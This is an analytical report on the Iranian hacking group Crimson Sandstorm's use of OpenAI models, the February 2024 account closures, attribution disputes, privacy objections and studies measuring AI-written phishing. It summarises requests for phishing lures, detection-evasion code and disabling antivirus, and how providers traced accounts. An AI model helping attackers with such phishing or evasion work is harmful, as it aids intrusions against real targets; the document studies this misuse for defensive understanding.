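# Crimson Sandstorm's Use of OpenAI Models and the Account Closures of February 2024

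## What Crimson Sandstorm asked the models to do, and how its accounts were closed

On 14 February 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its major investor Microsoft announced that they had found five state-affiliated hacking groups using OpenAI's models and had closed the accounts they identified. A state-affiliated group is one that investigators judge to work for a government or in its interest. The models were large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write prose and code on request. Two of the five groups were Chinese, one was Russian, one North Korean and one Iranian. The Iranian group, which Microsoft calls Crimson Sandstorm, had asked for help with deceptive emails, code for apps and websites, and ways for malware to avoid detection.

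Almost everything known about the episode comes from two posts that OpenAI and Microsoft published that day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) has one line on each group. Microsoft's longer post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, contains most of the detail. Bob Rotsted, who led cybersecurity threat intelligence at OpenAI, called the disclosure one of the first of its kind from any AI company, according to Satter's Reuters report on the announcement, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*.

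### The group and its names

Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft formerly called CURIUM, is an Iranian hacking group active since at least 2017. Microsoft assesses that it is connected to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its targets have included the defence, maritime shipping, transportation, healthcare and technology sectors. It has often relied on social engineering, which means tricking people, and on watering hole attacks, which plant malicious code on websites the intended victims are likely to visit. It uses both methods to deliver its own malware, written with Microsoft's .NET programming tools. Other security firms track roughly the same group as Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc or TA456.

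The word "roughly" is needed because a security firm seldom sees the people behind an attack. It sees malware, servers, email addresses and victims, groups the traces that seem to belong together, and names the resulting cluster. Firms have different customers, so they see different traces. CrowdStrike, which uses the name Imperial Kitten, attributes the confusion over names to these differences in what each vendor can see, and therefore doubts that a universal naming standard is possible.

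Sources differ on the group's names and dates. Microsoft currently lists Imperial Kitten beside three separate groups: Crimson Sandstorm, Cuboid Sandstorm and Smoke Sandstorm. ("Sandstorm" marks a group as Iranian, and the first word identifies which one.) CrowdStrike's profile of Imperial Kitten in *Discover the adversaries targeting your industry* covers all three and adds APT35, a name Microsoft applies to another group, Mint Sandstorm. MITRE, a non-profit with a widely used catalogue of hacking groups, dates CURIUM's activity from July 2018 rather than 2017.

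Later efforts have only partly resolved this. When the two firms published a joint table of equivalent names in 2025, in Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming*, they said they were not trying to create a single standard. SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, from mid-2026, treats Smoke Sandstorm as a separate cluster and warns against taking the labels as one-to-one aliases. In August 2026, Group-IB was still writing about Tortoiseshell while Kaspersky called the same hackers Mirage Kitten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tortoiseshell Expands Malware Toolset With New Backdoor, SSH Tunnel*. Some of the tools Group-IB found resembled those of UNC1549, another name for Smoke Sandstorm. A finding about Imperial Kitten or Tortoiseshell is therefore probably, but not certainly, about the people whose accounts OpenAI closed.

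The link to the Revolutionary Guard is also a judgement, though more than one organization has reached it. In November 2023, CrowdStrike described a "suspected" connection in *IMPERIAL KITTEN Deploys Novel Malware Families in Middle East-Focused Operations* and said the group likely served the Guard's intelligence needs. Ten weeks after the OpenAI announcement, the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik, as set out in *Treasury Designates Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting U.S. Companies and Government Agencies* (2024). The department described the company as a front for the Guard's cyber command and said it was associated with several Iranian hacking groups, including Tortoiseshell. "Associated with" is a loose phrase, and the Treasury did not discuss the OpenAI accounts, but its public statement supports the private assessments and has legal consequences for the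 company.

### Emails, code and concealment

Microsoft sorted Crimson Sandstorm's requests under three headings: social engineering, scripting and the evasion of detection.

The social engineering requests were for phishing emails, which attackers usually send at the start of an intrusion. These emails use a believable sender and subject to get someone to open a file, visit a page or give up a password. Microsoft gave two examples. One email pretended to come from an international development agency. The other tried to lure prominent feminists to a website on feminism that the attackers had built. The owner of such a site can record details of a visitor's computer, ask for a login or offer a download containing malware. Neither company said whether the group ever sent these emails. OpenAI inferred their purpose, describing them as content "likely for spear-phishing campaigns", which are phishing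 campaigns aimed at a particular person or group.

Press reports published the same day credited the models with more than Microsoft's post did. In an Associated Press report, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, Bajak (2024) added that the AI helps to speed up and boost email production. Satter wrote that the Iranian hackers used the models to make their emails more convincing. Both claims are plausible, but Microsoft's post contains nothing about how quickly the group produced the emails or how well they read.

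Under scripting, Microsoft listed short pieces of code that "appear intended to support" building apps and websites, exchanging data with remote servers, web scraping (copying information from websites automatically), running tasks when a user signs in, and sending information from a computer by email. An attacker could use a website as a lure and scraping to gather facts about the people it is meant to attract. Exchanging data with a remote server could give malware a channel for receiving orders and sending back stolen data, known as command and control, and a task that runs at sign-in could start the malware again after the victim restarts the machine. The email request fits this group particularly well, because three months earlier CrowdStrike had described two families of Imperial Kitten malware that received their orders and returned their results through email accounts.

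All of this is also ordinary programming. A booking site connects to remote servers and sends email, and plenty of office software starts when the user signs in. If a stranger had typed the same requests, nobody could have told from the code alone that anything was wrong. The requests look sinister largely because Microsoft already believed it knew who was typing them. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, came close to saying this when he told Satter that the hackers were "just using this technology like any other user".

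The requests about detection are harder to explain as innocent. According to Microsoft, the group tried to get help with writing code that would evade detection, disabling antivirus software through Windows settings, and deleting files after a program had closed. System administrators do some of these things for good reasons, but together, and from this group, the requests suggest the stage after a break-in, when an attacker wants to stay on a machine unnoticed and leave little evidence.

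Crimson Sandstorm was the only one of the five groups for which Microsoft used the evasion heading. It was also the only one without an entry for reconnaissance, meaning questions about targets, technologies or topics of interest. This suggests that the Iranian group used the models mainly to produce usable material, such as emails and code, and less to gather information. But Microsoft called its profiles a sample of the activity it had observed, so the missing entry does not prove that the group never asked such questions.

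### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and Microsoft agree on the emails and mostly on the scripting, but they describe the work on detection differently. OpenAI wrote that Crimson Sandstorm was "researching common ways malware could evade detection". That sounds like background reading, and the word "common" suggests material found in textbooks and security blogs. Microsoft wrote of "attempting to use LLMs for assistance in developing code to evade detection", which is a request for help writing usable code.

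The two descriptions can both be true, since a person may ask how something is generally done and then ask for the code. Microsoft's post contains both versions. Its introductory paragraph mentions only requests about "ways in which an attacker might evade detection", and the code appears further down, in the itemised list. News outlets reported one or the other. Bajak wrote that the Iranians were "studying" evasion, whereas The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* mentioned developing code. The Record also combined the activities of the Iranian and North Korean groups in one sentence, so a reader could easily think Crimson Sandstorm had researched software vulnerabilities. Of the two groups, Microsoft reported such research only for the North Koreans.

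The posts do not establish how the models answered Crimson Sandstorm's evasion requests, the most worrying thing the group asked for. Microsoft reported that the model had declined to help Salmon Typhoon, one of the Chinese groups, with code that might be malicious, but it made no such remark about Crimson Sandstorm. There is little support for reading that silence as a sign that the models complied, or for concluding that the evasion requests failed because Microsoft used the word "attempting" for them and not for the group's emails or scripts.

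### The other four groups

The rest of the announcement is useful mainly for comparison.

- Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group better known as Fancy Bear, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and wanted help with basic scripts.
- Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that overlaps with the one others call Kimsuky, looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea, asked about publicly known software flaws and drafted text for phishing.
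- Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, researched companies and security tools, debugged code and generated scripts, and produced content that it could use to manipulate targets.
- Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, translated technical papers, asked about intelligence agencies and notable individuals, and looked for coding errors and for ways to hide programs running on a computer.

All five groups got help with scripting from the models. OpenAI said they generally used its services to look up open-source information, translate, find coding errors and run basic coding tasks, and judged that its models gave attackers only "limited, incremental" help.

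### How the companies found the accounts

The investigation began outside ChatGPT. Microsoft said that it tracked more than 300 threat actors at the time, 160 of them tied to states. Its analysts and automated systems monitor the digital identities and infrastructure these groups use, such as rented servers, web domains and email accounts, and continually compare them to notice when a group tries something new. CrowdStrike's November 2023 report, for example, lists several dozen server addresses and domains linked to Imperial Kitten. CrowdStrike attributed them to the group with low confidence, since linking a server to a group is a judgement and can be wrong.

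Microsoft said it collected the activity "from known threat actor infrastructure" and shared it with OpenAI, so that OpenAI could look for abuse on its platform. OpenAI's own investigators use the company's models, among other means, to pursue leads, analyse how an adversary interacts with the service and assess its goals. OpenAI then terminated "the identified OpenAI accounts". Microsoft said it had disabled "all accounts and assets associated with Crimson Sandstorm".

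"All" and "identified" mean the same thing in practice, because a company can only close the accounts it has found. The method only works on hackers who reach the model through servers or identities that Microsoft already connects with them. It would provide no lead on a member of the same group who used a new email address and a connection Microsoft had not linked to the group. OpenAI's investigators may have found more accounts by starting from Microsoft's leads, but the company did not say so, and it conceded that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse.

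Along with the findings, Microsoft announced four principles for such cases. It will act against identified malicious groups that use its AI services, for example by disabling their accounts. It will notify other AI providers when it detects a group on their systems, and pass on the relevant data. It will regularly exchange information with others in the field and tell the public what it has found and done, "as appropriate". Under this policy, Microsoft can ban a group because of who it is, even if its requests are harmless. Burt told Satter that Microsoft did not want these groups to have the technology at all, whether or not they had broken a law or the terms of service. The ban did not cover Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Burt defended the distinction by saying AI was "both new and incredibly powerful".

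That rule depends heavily on correct attribution. If Microsoft had tied an account to Crimson Sandstorm by mistake, harmless requests would not have kept it open. Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because neither company published the evidence connecting the closed accounts to the group.

### What the companies did not disclose

When Reuters asked, neither Burt nor Rotsted would say how much activity there had been or how many accounts the companies had suspended, Satter reported. It is therefore unclear how many accounts Crimson Sandstorm had.

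The posts also omit the dates of the group's use. Microsoft placed Salmon Typhoon's activity "throughout 2023" but gave no period for the Iranian group, so it is unclear how long the group had access before its accounts were closed. The companies did not identify the model versions either. OpenAI mentioned GPT-4, its best model at the time, only when it cited earlier tests of what that model could do for an attacker. The companies published only paraphrases, with no full prompts or answers. They named no victim and did not connect any of the text or code to a particular intrusion. Microsoft did say that its research with OpenAI had "not identified significant attacks" that used the models it monitored closely. That statement covers all five groups together, and Microsoft did not define "significant".

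Withholding some of these details is easy to justify, since full prompts could instruct other attackers and precise dates could show a group how its accounts were found. It is harder to justify withholding the number of accounts on those grounds. Without it, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the announcement described a sustained effort by the group or a few curious operators.

Iranian diplomatic officials did not immediately return messages from Reuters, and neither did their Russian and North Korean counterparts. Only China's government responded in Satter's report, with its embassy in Washington rejecting "groundless smears and accusations". The Associated Press report by Bajak also has no Iranian comment.

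### The privacy objection

Six days after the announcement, the security technologist Bruce Schneier raised a different complaint in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024). He wrote that the companies could only know what the hackers had asked by spying on chatbot sessions. He assumed the terms of service allowed this and was not surprised, but he thought the announcement confirmed that the companies were watching how people use AI.

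Readers disputed this in the comments under his post. One compared the practice to an email provider's spam filter. Another made the stronger point that the companies might have detected the hackers by other means and only then looked at their use of the models. In that case, the findings would show that the companies can read chats, but not that they read everyone's. Microsoft's description of the detection supports the second reader. Schneier quoted a passage from a companion publication, Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI*, which leaves out the sentence about known infrastructure.

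In June 2024, Schneier returned to the subject with Barath Raghavan in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, published on Schneier on Security. They answered the objection that "spying" is an unfair word because everybody expects a cloud company to monitor its users. They drew on the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, who noticed in the 1990s that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks of its own youth as normal and so missed the size of the long decline. They argued that expectations of privacy slip in the same way, so the fact that people now expect monitoring doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. This is a good argument against the spam-filter comparison. It is weaker against the claim that the companies looked only at accounts they already had reason to suspect, because such a targeted search would also be defensible by a much older standard of privacy.

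The companies explained how they came to suspect these users, but they did not establish whether the search really was targeted. Somebody, or some software, must have gone through the content of the users' conversations, since nobody could describe an email to prominent feminists from connection records alone. Microsoft wrote that it had "observed" requests, which could mean that its analysts saw OpenAI users' prompts directly or that OpenAI looked them up and reported back. Neither company said which it was, how long OpenAI had kept the conversations, or whether OpenAI also scans the chats of users whom nobody has flagged.

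## The argument that the models added little

OpenAI and Microsoft published few details about the accounts, but both assessed how much the models had helped. OpenAI wrote that the activity was consistent with earlier tests, in which GPT-4 had offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what public tools that don't use AI could already do. Microsoft wrote that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool". The company had not yet seen them use AI in particularly new ways, and it had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored.

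The companies claimed that the attackers had gained little from the models, not that they had gained nothing. Attackers who do familiar things faster have gained something even if none of their techniques is new, as the word "productivity" implies.

### Uplift as a comparison

Researchers who study the misuse of AI use the term "uplift" for how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. A model that writes an excellent phishing email provides no uplift if the attacker could have written one just as good in the same time.

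How much a model adds depends on what the attacker already has. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with public tools, which would include search engines and published code. That is a sensible baseline for a member of the public, but Crimson Sandstorm also had programmers, its own malware and years of practice at deceiving people. If GPT-4 added little to what anyone could find online, it should have added even less for this group.

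Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, argued in CPO Magazine that any group effective enough for Microsoft to track could probably write software well already, so AI would mostly make it more efficient. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports similar views from experts about the stage at which an intruder moves from one computer to others on the same network. Some doubted that a model would extend what skilled humans can already do there, and some thought weaker attackers would gain more than strong ones. The experts were giving informed opinions rather than measurements, and their numerical estimates for that stage varied widely.

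### The tests of GPT-4

The evidence OpenAI cited comes from its *GPT-4 System Card*, a 2023 document on the model's risks. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry to law. Those working on cybersecurity tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws and help with social engineering. The experts had access to early versions of the model, including one with few safety limits, so the weak results probably reflect the limits of GPT-4's abilities more than its refusals.

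GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the source code was short enough to process at once, but it did poorly at building exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. It also struggled to list suitable targets for social engineering and to use recent information in phishing messages. But when an expert supplied the background on a target, it drafted realistic messages, and one tester used it to write tailored emails to a company's employees.

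OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no "ready-made upgrade" for social engineering. It found that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting flaws or moving through a network, and judged it worse than those tools at discovering new flaws. It thought GPT-4 might speed up some tasks, such as reading logs or summarising data collected in an attack.

This supports the companies' verdict, though less directly than OpenAI's announcement implies. Drafting phishing messages was the social engineering task GPT-4 did best, and Crimson Sandstorm asked for help with it. The system card's cybersecurity findings don't cover the group's other requests, which were for ordinary scripts and help with hiding on a computer. The card's introduction also states, less reassuringly, that GPT-4 continued a trend of "potentially lowering the cost of certain steps" in a successful attack, and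 gives social engineering as an example.

OpenAI did not publish a measurement of the difference. Testers studying weapons proliferation put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours. The GPT-4 system card gives no such timings for phishing or code. OpenAI also acknowledged that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. Such testers are badly placed to notice how much a model helps someone writing in a second language.

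The results also apply to a particular model used in a particular way. IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* reports that in April 2024, researchers ran GPT-4 as an agent, a program that works through a task in steps by itself, and it exploited 87% of the already public flaws they gave it. GPT-4 therefore did better at exploits than its system card had suggested. This does little to change the verdict on Crimson Sandstorm, which is not known to have asked for exploits, but it is a good reason not to apply a finding from 2023 to later models.

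### What the group could already do

The group's history is the better evidence for the companies' view. Security firms had been publishing research on the group since September 2019, when, according to SecurityWeek, Symantec described attacks on 11 IT companies, mostly in Saudi Arabia. The research covers nearly everything the group later asked a chatbot about.

Crimson Sandstorm's most patient deception used an invented woman named Marcella Flores. According to Proofpoint's *I Knew You Were Trouble*, published in 2021, "Marcella" had a Facebook photo by 2018 and by 2019 was online friends with an employee at a small subsidiary of an aerospace contractor. For at least eight months the hackers sent the employee harmless emails, photographs and a video. In June 2021 they sent a "diet survey", a spreadsheet that drew on earlier conversations and contained malware, but Proofpoint blocked it.

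Marcella was one persona among many. Facebook removed a network of accounts that included hers in July 2021, and *Taking Action Against Hackers in Iran* (Dvilyanski and Agranovich, 2021) described fake recruiters, defence workers, journalists and staff of non-governmental organisations. A group with practice at impersonating charity workers did not need a model to come up with the idea of an email posing as one from a development agency. The operation was small and selective. The Record reported that Facebook took down fewer than 200 accounts and warned fewer than 200 targets.

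Facebook also traced part of the malware to Mahak Rayan Afraz, an IT company in Tehran with ties to the Revolutionary Guard, so the group could apparently get code from professionals. The U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned the company in 2024 under its newer name, Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik. Facebook told reporters, however, that it had no solid evidence linking the hackers themselves to an Iranian government body.

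If American prosecutors are right, people at that company could also phish on a large scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals for Multi-Year Cyber Campaign* (2024) announced charges against three of the company's employees and a fourth man over attacks between 2016 and 2021. The conspirators allegedly built an application to organise and send their phishing emails, tested the emails beforehand, posed as women, and compromised more than 200,000 employee accounts at a single victim. The men remained at large, and the announcement doesn't mention Tortoiseshell or any other name for the group.

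The attacker-built website on feminism had a precedent too. In 2019 Mercer and Rascagneres, of Cisco's research team Talos, found a site called Hire Military Heroes, which offered American veterans a free job-hunting app. The app showed a progress bar that almost filled, then an error, while it fetched one program to profile the computer and another to control it remotely. Talos had no proof that anyone had fallen for the site. Dvilyanski and Agranovich found that by 2021 the group was running fake recruitment sites for particular defence companies and a copy of a U.S. Department of Labor job site.

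Later the group also broke into real websites. PwC's *Yellow Liderc ships its scripts and delivers IMAPLoader malware* (2023) describes watering hole attacks from 2022 onwards, aimed mainly at shipping and logistics around the Mediterranean. Code planted on the sites recorded each visitor's location and device, and some visitors who looked valuable received the IMAPLoader malware.

The requests for code and concealment can be set beside this earlier work one by one.

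| Request reported in 2024 | Earlier work by the group |
|---|---|
| Building apps and websites | Fake job site with its own installer, 2019 (Mercer and Rascagneres) |
| Exchanging data with remote servers | The same installer downloaded its malware from a remote server |
| Web scraping | No close match; the nearest is the code that profiled website visitors, 2022–23 (PwC) |
| Running a task when the user signs in | LEMPO, the malware in Marcella's survey, started at every login, 2021 (Proofpoint) |
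| Sending information from a computer by email | The 2019 malware, LEMPO and IMAPLoader all did this |
| Evading detection | IMAPLoader hid its window and ran inside a legitimate Microsoft program (PwC) |
| Disabling antivirus software | No close match; LEMPO listed the antivirus products it found but left them running |
| Deleting files after a program closes | LEMPO deleted its logs 30 seconds after emailing them (Proofpoint) |

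Two rows have no real precedent. Web scraping is routine programming, and people who could write IMAPLoader could probably do it. The antivirus request is more interesting, because it concerns something attackers badly want to do and the published research doesn't show this group doing it. But that research covers only the malware investigators caught, so the group may have done it undetected.

This comparison works only if the earlier malware dates from a time when the group had no chatbot. The malware from 2019 and 2021 does, but the timing of IMAPLoader is less clear. IMAPLoader is the malware most firmly tied to the group, and MITRE ATT&CK's *IMAPLoader* (2024) associates it exclusively with Crimson Sandstorm. CrowdStrike dates the first sighting to 1 September 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and PwC found that a version from that month already had the same functions.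 But the version that PwC saw running inside a Microsoft program has a creation date of 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Creation dates are easy to fake (another of the group's files is dated 2101), and this way of running it had been public since 2020. Nothing suggests that a model helped with this version, but it can't prove what the group could do without one.

### The search for a ship

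The most serious act attributed to the group around the time of the account closures was a search, on 27 January 2024, for the location of a particular ship. Five days later, Iran-backed Houthi forces in Yemen attacked that ship with missiles. Amazon Web Services' *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*, published in November 2025, reports the search and two earlier intrusions by the group, which it calls Imperial Kitten. In December 2021 the group broke into a vessel's platform for AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their identity and position, and in August 2022 it gained access to security cameras aboard a ship.

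Amazon did not name the ship, but The Hacker News (2025) connected the account to the *Koi*, a Liberian-flagged cargo ship that the Houthis claimed to have hit. But U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) reported at the time that two anti-ship ballistic missiles, probably aimed at the *Koi*, landed in the water and did no damage.

Amazon called the correlation "unmistakable". The timing is suggestive, but Amazon published no evidence that the hackers passed the ship's position to the Houthis, who may have had other ways to find it. The usual doubt also remains about whether Imperial Kitten and Crimson Sandstorm are exactly the same people.

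No source links any of this to a large language model. Amazon's account doesn't mention one, and Microsoft listed no questions about ships among Crimson Sandstorm's requests. If Amazon is right, the group was helping to aim missiles less than two weeks before OpenAI announced the closures, using a kind of access it had first gained in 2021. A few code snippets and a phishing email look minor by comparison, which is roughly what the companies were saying.

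### What a track record can't settle

All this history shows that the group could do the work, but the work took time. The group spent years building up the Marcella Flores persona for an attack that Proofpoint stopped, and Dvilyanski and Agranovich noted how much time it put into its deceptions generally. If a model cut that time, the group gained something that a list of its earlier achievements wouldn't show.

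Skill also varies within a group. Talos suspected that several teams of differing ability had built different parts of the 2019 malware, and Facebook found that an outside company had written some of the group's code. The person using ChatGPT may have been a phishing specialist who couldn't program, or a new recruit. Without the model, somebody like that would have had to ask a busy colleague or spend an afternoon searching, so it could have helped them considerably even though the group as a whole learned nothing.

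The group also made basic programming mistakes. Talos rated the 2019 malware as unsophisticated partly because its programmers had left the login details for an email account inside it, where any investigator could read them. LEMPO, in 2021, and the later IMAPLoader had the same weakness. The group's programmers therefore had room to improve, and Thacker's assumption that they were already proficient is only partly right. But none of the requests Microsoft listed was about fixing this weakness.

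A model that writes fluent English could help a group like this far more with its emails than with its code. IMAPLoader checked a mail folder labelled "Recive" for commands, and CrowdStrike took such errors as a sign that the author was probably not a native English speaker. But the person who misspelled the folder name may not have written the lures, and whoever played Marcella corresponded with the target for eight months without scaring them off. To settle how much the model helped with the emails, someone would have to compare those the group wrote itself with those the model wrote for it, and OpenAI and Microsoft have published none of the latter.

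## The argument that the help mattered more than the companies said

The case against the companies' verdict starts with the time Crimson Sandstorm's work took. If a model does part of that work, the same staff can attack more targets or prepare each attack better.

### Saved time as uplift

On 24 January 2024, three weeks before the announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast of how AI would help attackers over the next two years. It counted efficiency as part of the "uplift" that AI would give them. The forecast rated the expected gain for three kinds of attacker and five kinds of task. From lowest to highest, the ratings were minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant.

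| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, commercial suppliers, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
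| Getting stolen data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The assessment names no groups, but Crimson Sandstorm probably belongs in the middle column, because the NCSC has elsewhere called Iran "less sophisticated than Russia and China". If so, the NCSC agreed with the companies about how much AI would help with the group's code, but expected it to help noticeably more with the group's emails than the companies did.

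The NCSC expected AI to help considerably with phishing, mainly because models remove the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often give a phishing email away, and because attackers can use public models for this without building anything themselves. It expected reconnaissance to become quicker and more precise, particularly the search for vulnerable devices, while malware would still depend on human expertise. The NCSC thought AI could generate malware that evades security filters only if someone had trained it on good exploit data, so an ordinary chatbot was unlikely to help much with Crimson Sandstorm's evasion requests.

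The NCSC wrote that attackers of every type were already using AI, and that models could already produce convincing lures. Its ratings, however, were forecasts, with no published measurements to support them. They are also slightly inconsistent, since the predicted uplift in social engineering for capable states is only "moderate" in the text, one step below the rating in the table.

The companies could accept nearly all of this, since Microsoft had called AI a productivity tool. In October 2025 Michael Flossman, OpenAI's head of threat intelligence engineering, was still describing "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case the company had disrupted, Scripps News reported. The NCSC also expected existing techniques to improve and did not predict new ones. The two sides mostly disagree about how much efficiency matters, which depends on what holds a particular group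 back. Saving time helps a lot when a group has more targets than it can get to, and less when its list is short.

The NCSC revised its forecast in May 2025 with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which identifies the discovery and exploitation of software flaws as the most significant development, replacing phishing. The update has no ratings table, but it says attackers are almost certainly already using AI in several ways, including for social engineering and to generate basic malware. It expects most groups outside the most capable states to rely on commercial and open-source models. The new forecast presents AI as a larger threat overall, but it adds little to the case about Crimson Sandstorm, which is not known to have asked for exploits.

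Microsoft's language has shifted too. Its *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes attackers building AI into their work to gain speed and scale. It calls AI a "force multiplier" for writing text and code, and lists more believable emails and higher click rates among the benefits. People still choose the targets and decide when to strike. "Force multiplier" sounds much more serious than the earlier "productivity tool", but it describes a similar kind of help, and Microsoft was judging later models.

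### What the phishing experiments measured

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested AI phishing on 101 people recruited through campus flyers and university mailing lists. The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that their clicks would be tracked, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. Generic spam got 12% of its recipients to click a link. The click rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

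The tool searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and its emails cost about four cents each. The researchers did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person.

The matching 54% figures are weaker evidence than they look. The human experts wrote one email, an invitation to join research projects, and sent it to their whole group, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. It also used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the account closures. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same participants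 and click rates, so it is not a second result.

A far larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), points to a different conclusion. It targeted about 7,700 employees of a university in Braunschweig, Germany, during the university's regular phishing training. About 4% of recipients clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. The rate rose to 10.0% for emails that models personalised from web searches, at about three cents each. It was 24.2% for emails that a researcher personalised by hand, even though the researcher allowed only seven minutes for each.

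The AI's emails were clearly more effective than mass phishing but less effective than those a skilled person wrote in a hurry. Czybik and colleagues regard their 10% as a lower bound, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers used fairly small models on their own hardware. One expert wrote all 100 of the manual emails, and other attackers may be less skilled.

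The people with the most public information about them were the least likely to fall for the AI's emails. About 6% of them clicked, compared with about 12% of those with less public information. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, and the emails became less personal. This finding is directly relevant to a lure for prominent feminists.

An earlier study by Heiding's team, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), is closer to Crimson Sandstorm's case because it tested GPT-4. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary of that study of 112 people, AI-written emails reached click rates of up to 44% and human-crafted ones up to 79%. Heiding and colleagues also found that three-quarters of AI emails from 2023 needed changes to be credible or relevant, while none from 2024 did. OpenAI closed Crimson Sandstorm's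 accounts by February 2024, so the group was probably using the weaker 2023 kind.

None of these experiments tested a Persian speaker writing to strangers in English, which is the most relevant case here. The human emails came from researchers who write such emails professionally. An operator who writes awkward English would start from a lower click rate, and a model that corrected it could help far more than the comparisons suggest. Microsoft seems to have thought so in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), which describes language support as attractive to attackers who rely on messages tailored to a target's job and relationships.

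The companies' best answer is that good prose is only part of a successful deception. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, participants who grew suspicious most often pointed to the sender, a problem that better writing does not fix. The group also kept a target's trust for months without a chatbot while posing as an invented woman named Marcella Flores.

Microsoft itself has helped to spread the more alarming reading. In its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, it advertised a 54% click rate for AI-automated phishing, calling it a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* gives the conventional phishing rate as 12%. Both percentages match the experiment with 101 people, where human experts also reached 54%. The 4.5-fold increase therefore mostly reflects the advantage of a well-targeted email over generic spam, whoever writes it. In the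 same report, Microsoft (2025) states that attackers got in through phishing in 8% of the incidents its response team handled in one financial year and 6% in the next. But only 4% of the team's cases were purely espionage, so the decline is weak evidence about groups like Crimson Sandstorm.

### How cheaper emails change a campaign

An example with invented numbers shows when saved labour matters. Suppose an operator has 40 hours. Researching a target takes 20 minutes and writing the email takes 10, while having a model write it and checking the result takes 4. One recipient in ten clicks, whether the operator or the model wrote the email.

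| | All by hand | Model writes only | Model researches and writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of work per email | 30 | 24 | 4 |
| Emails in 40 hours | 80 | 100 | 600 |
| Clicks from those emails | 8 | 10 | 60 |
| Hours needed to email 60 targets | 30 | 24 | 4 |
| Clicks from 60 targets | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If there are enough targets, an operator who gives the model both tasks gets 60 clicks from a week's work instead of 8. The model's emails could be much less effective than the operator's and still bring in more clicks overall, as long as more than about 1.3% of recipients clicked. Handing over only the writing adds two clicks. If the model's emails then did as badly against a person's as they did in Braunschweig, the week's 100 emails would produce about four clicks, fewer than the operator would get without the model.

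Crimson Sandstorm's reported use looks most like the middle column. Microsoft listed emails among the group's requests, but no research on targets. Such research took 23 of the 34 minutes that Heiding and colleagues spent per person, so a model could save the group about 11 minutes per person, or more if the writer struggles with English.

The last two rows matter for a selective group. If only 60 people are worth attacking, the model can save the operator time but can't add victims. The operator might use that time for longer, more patient deceptions, which would be a real gain, or might not. Heiding and colleagues found that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they were modelling criminals who want money from large audiences. Even under their most favourable assumptions, an attacker would need 2,859 targets to break even once the cost of building an automated tool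 was included. They concluded that full automation is always best, except for single, carefully aimed emails. Czybik and colleagues likewise thought the method would suit criminals seeking broad success more than attackers pursuing particular people.

### What a provider cannot see

These experiments all counted clicks, which OpenAI could not do for Crimson Sandstorm. It could see what people typed into the accounts it had identified and its models' responses. Once an operator copied an email out of the chat window, OpenAI could not see whether anyone sent it, who opened it or what happened next. The recipient's email filters may also miss it. The university's commercial filters flagged only one of the 3,949 phishing emails that the Braunschweig researchers tested on them.

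This limits how much we can conclude from the companies' statement that they had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. The statement's value as evidence depends on how likely they were to notice such an attack. If they would catch one in five, to take another invented number, they would have an 80% chance of finding nothing after a single attack.

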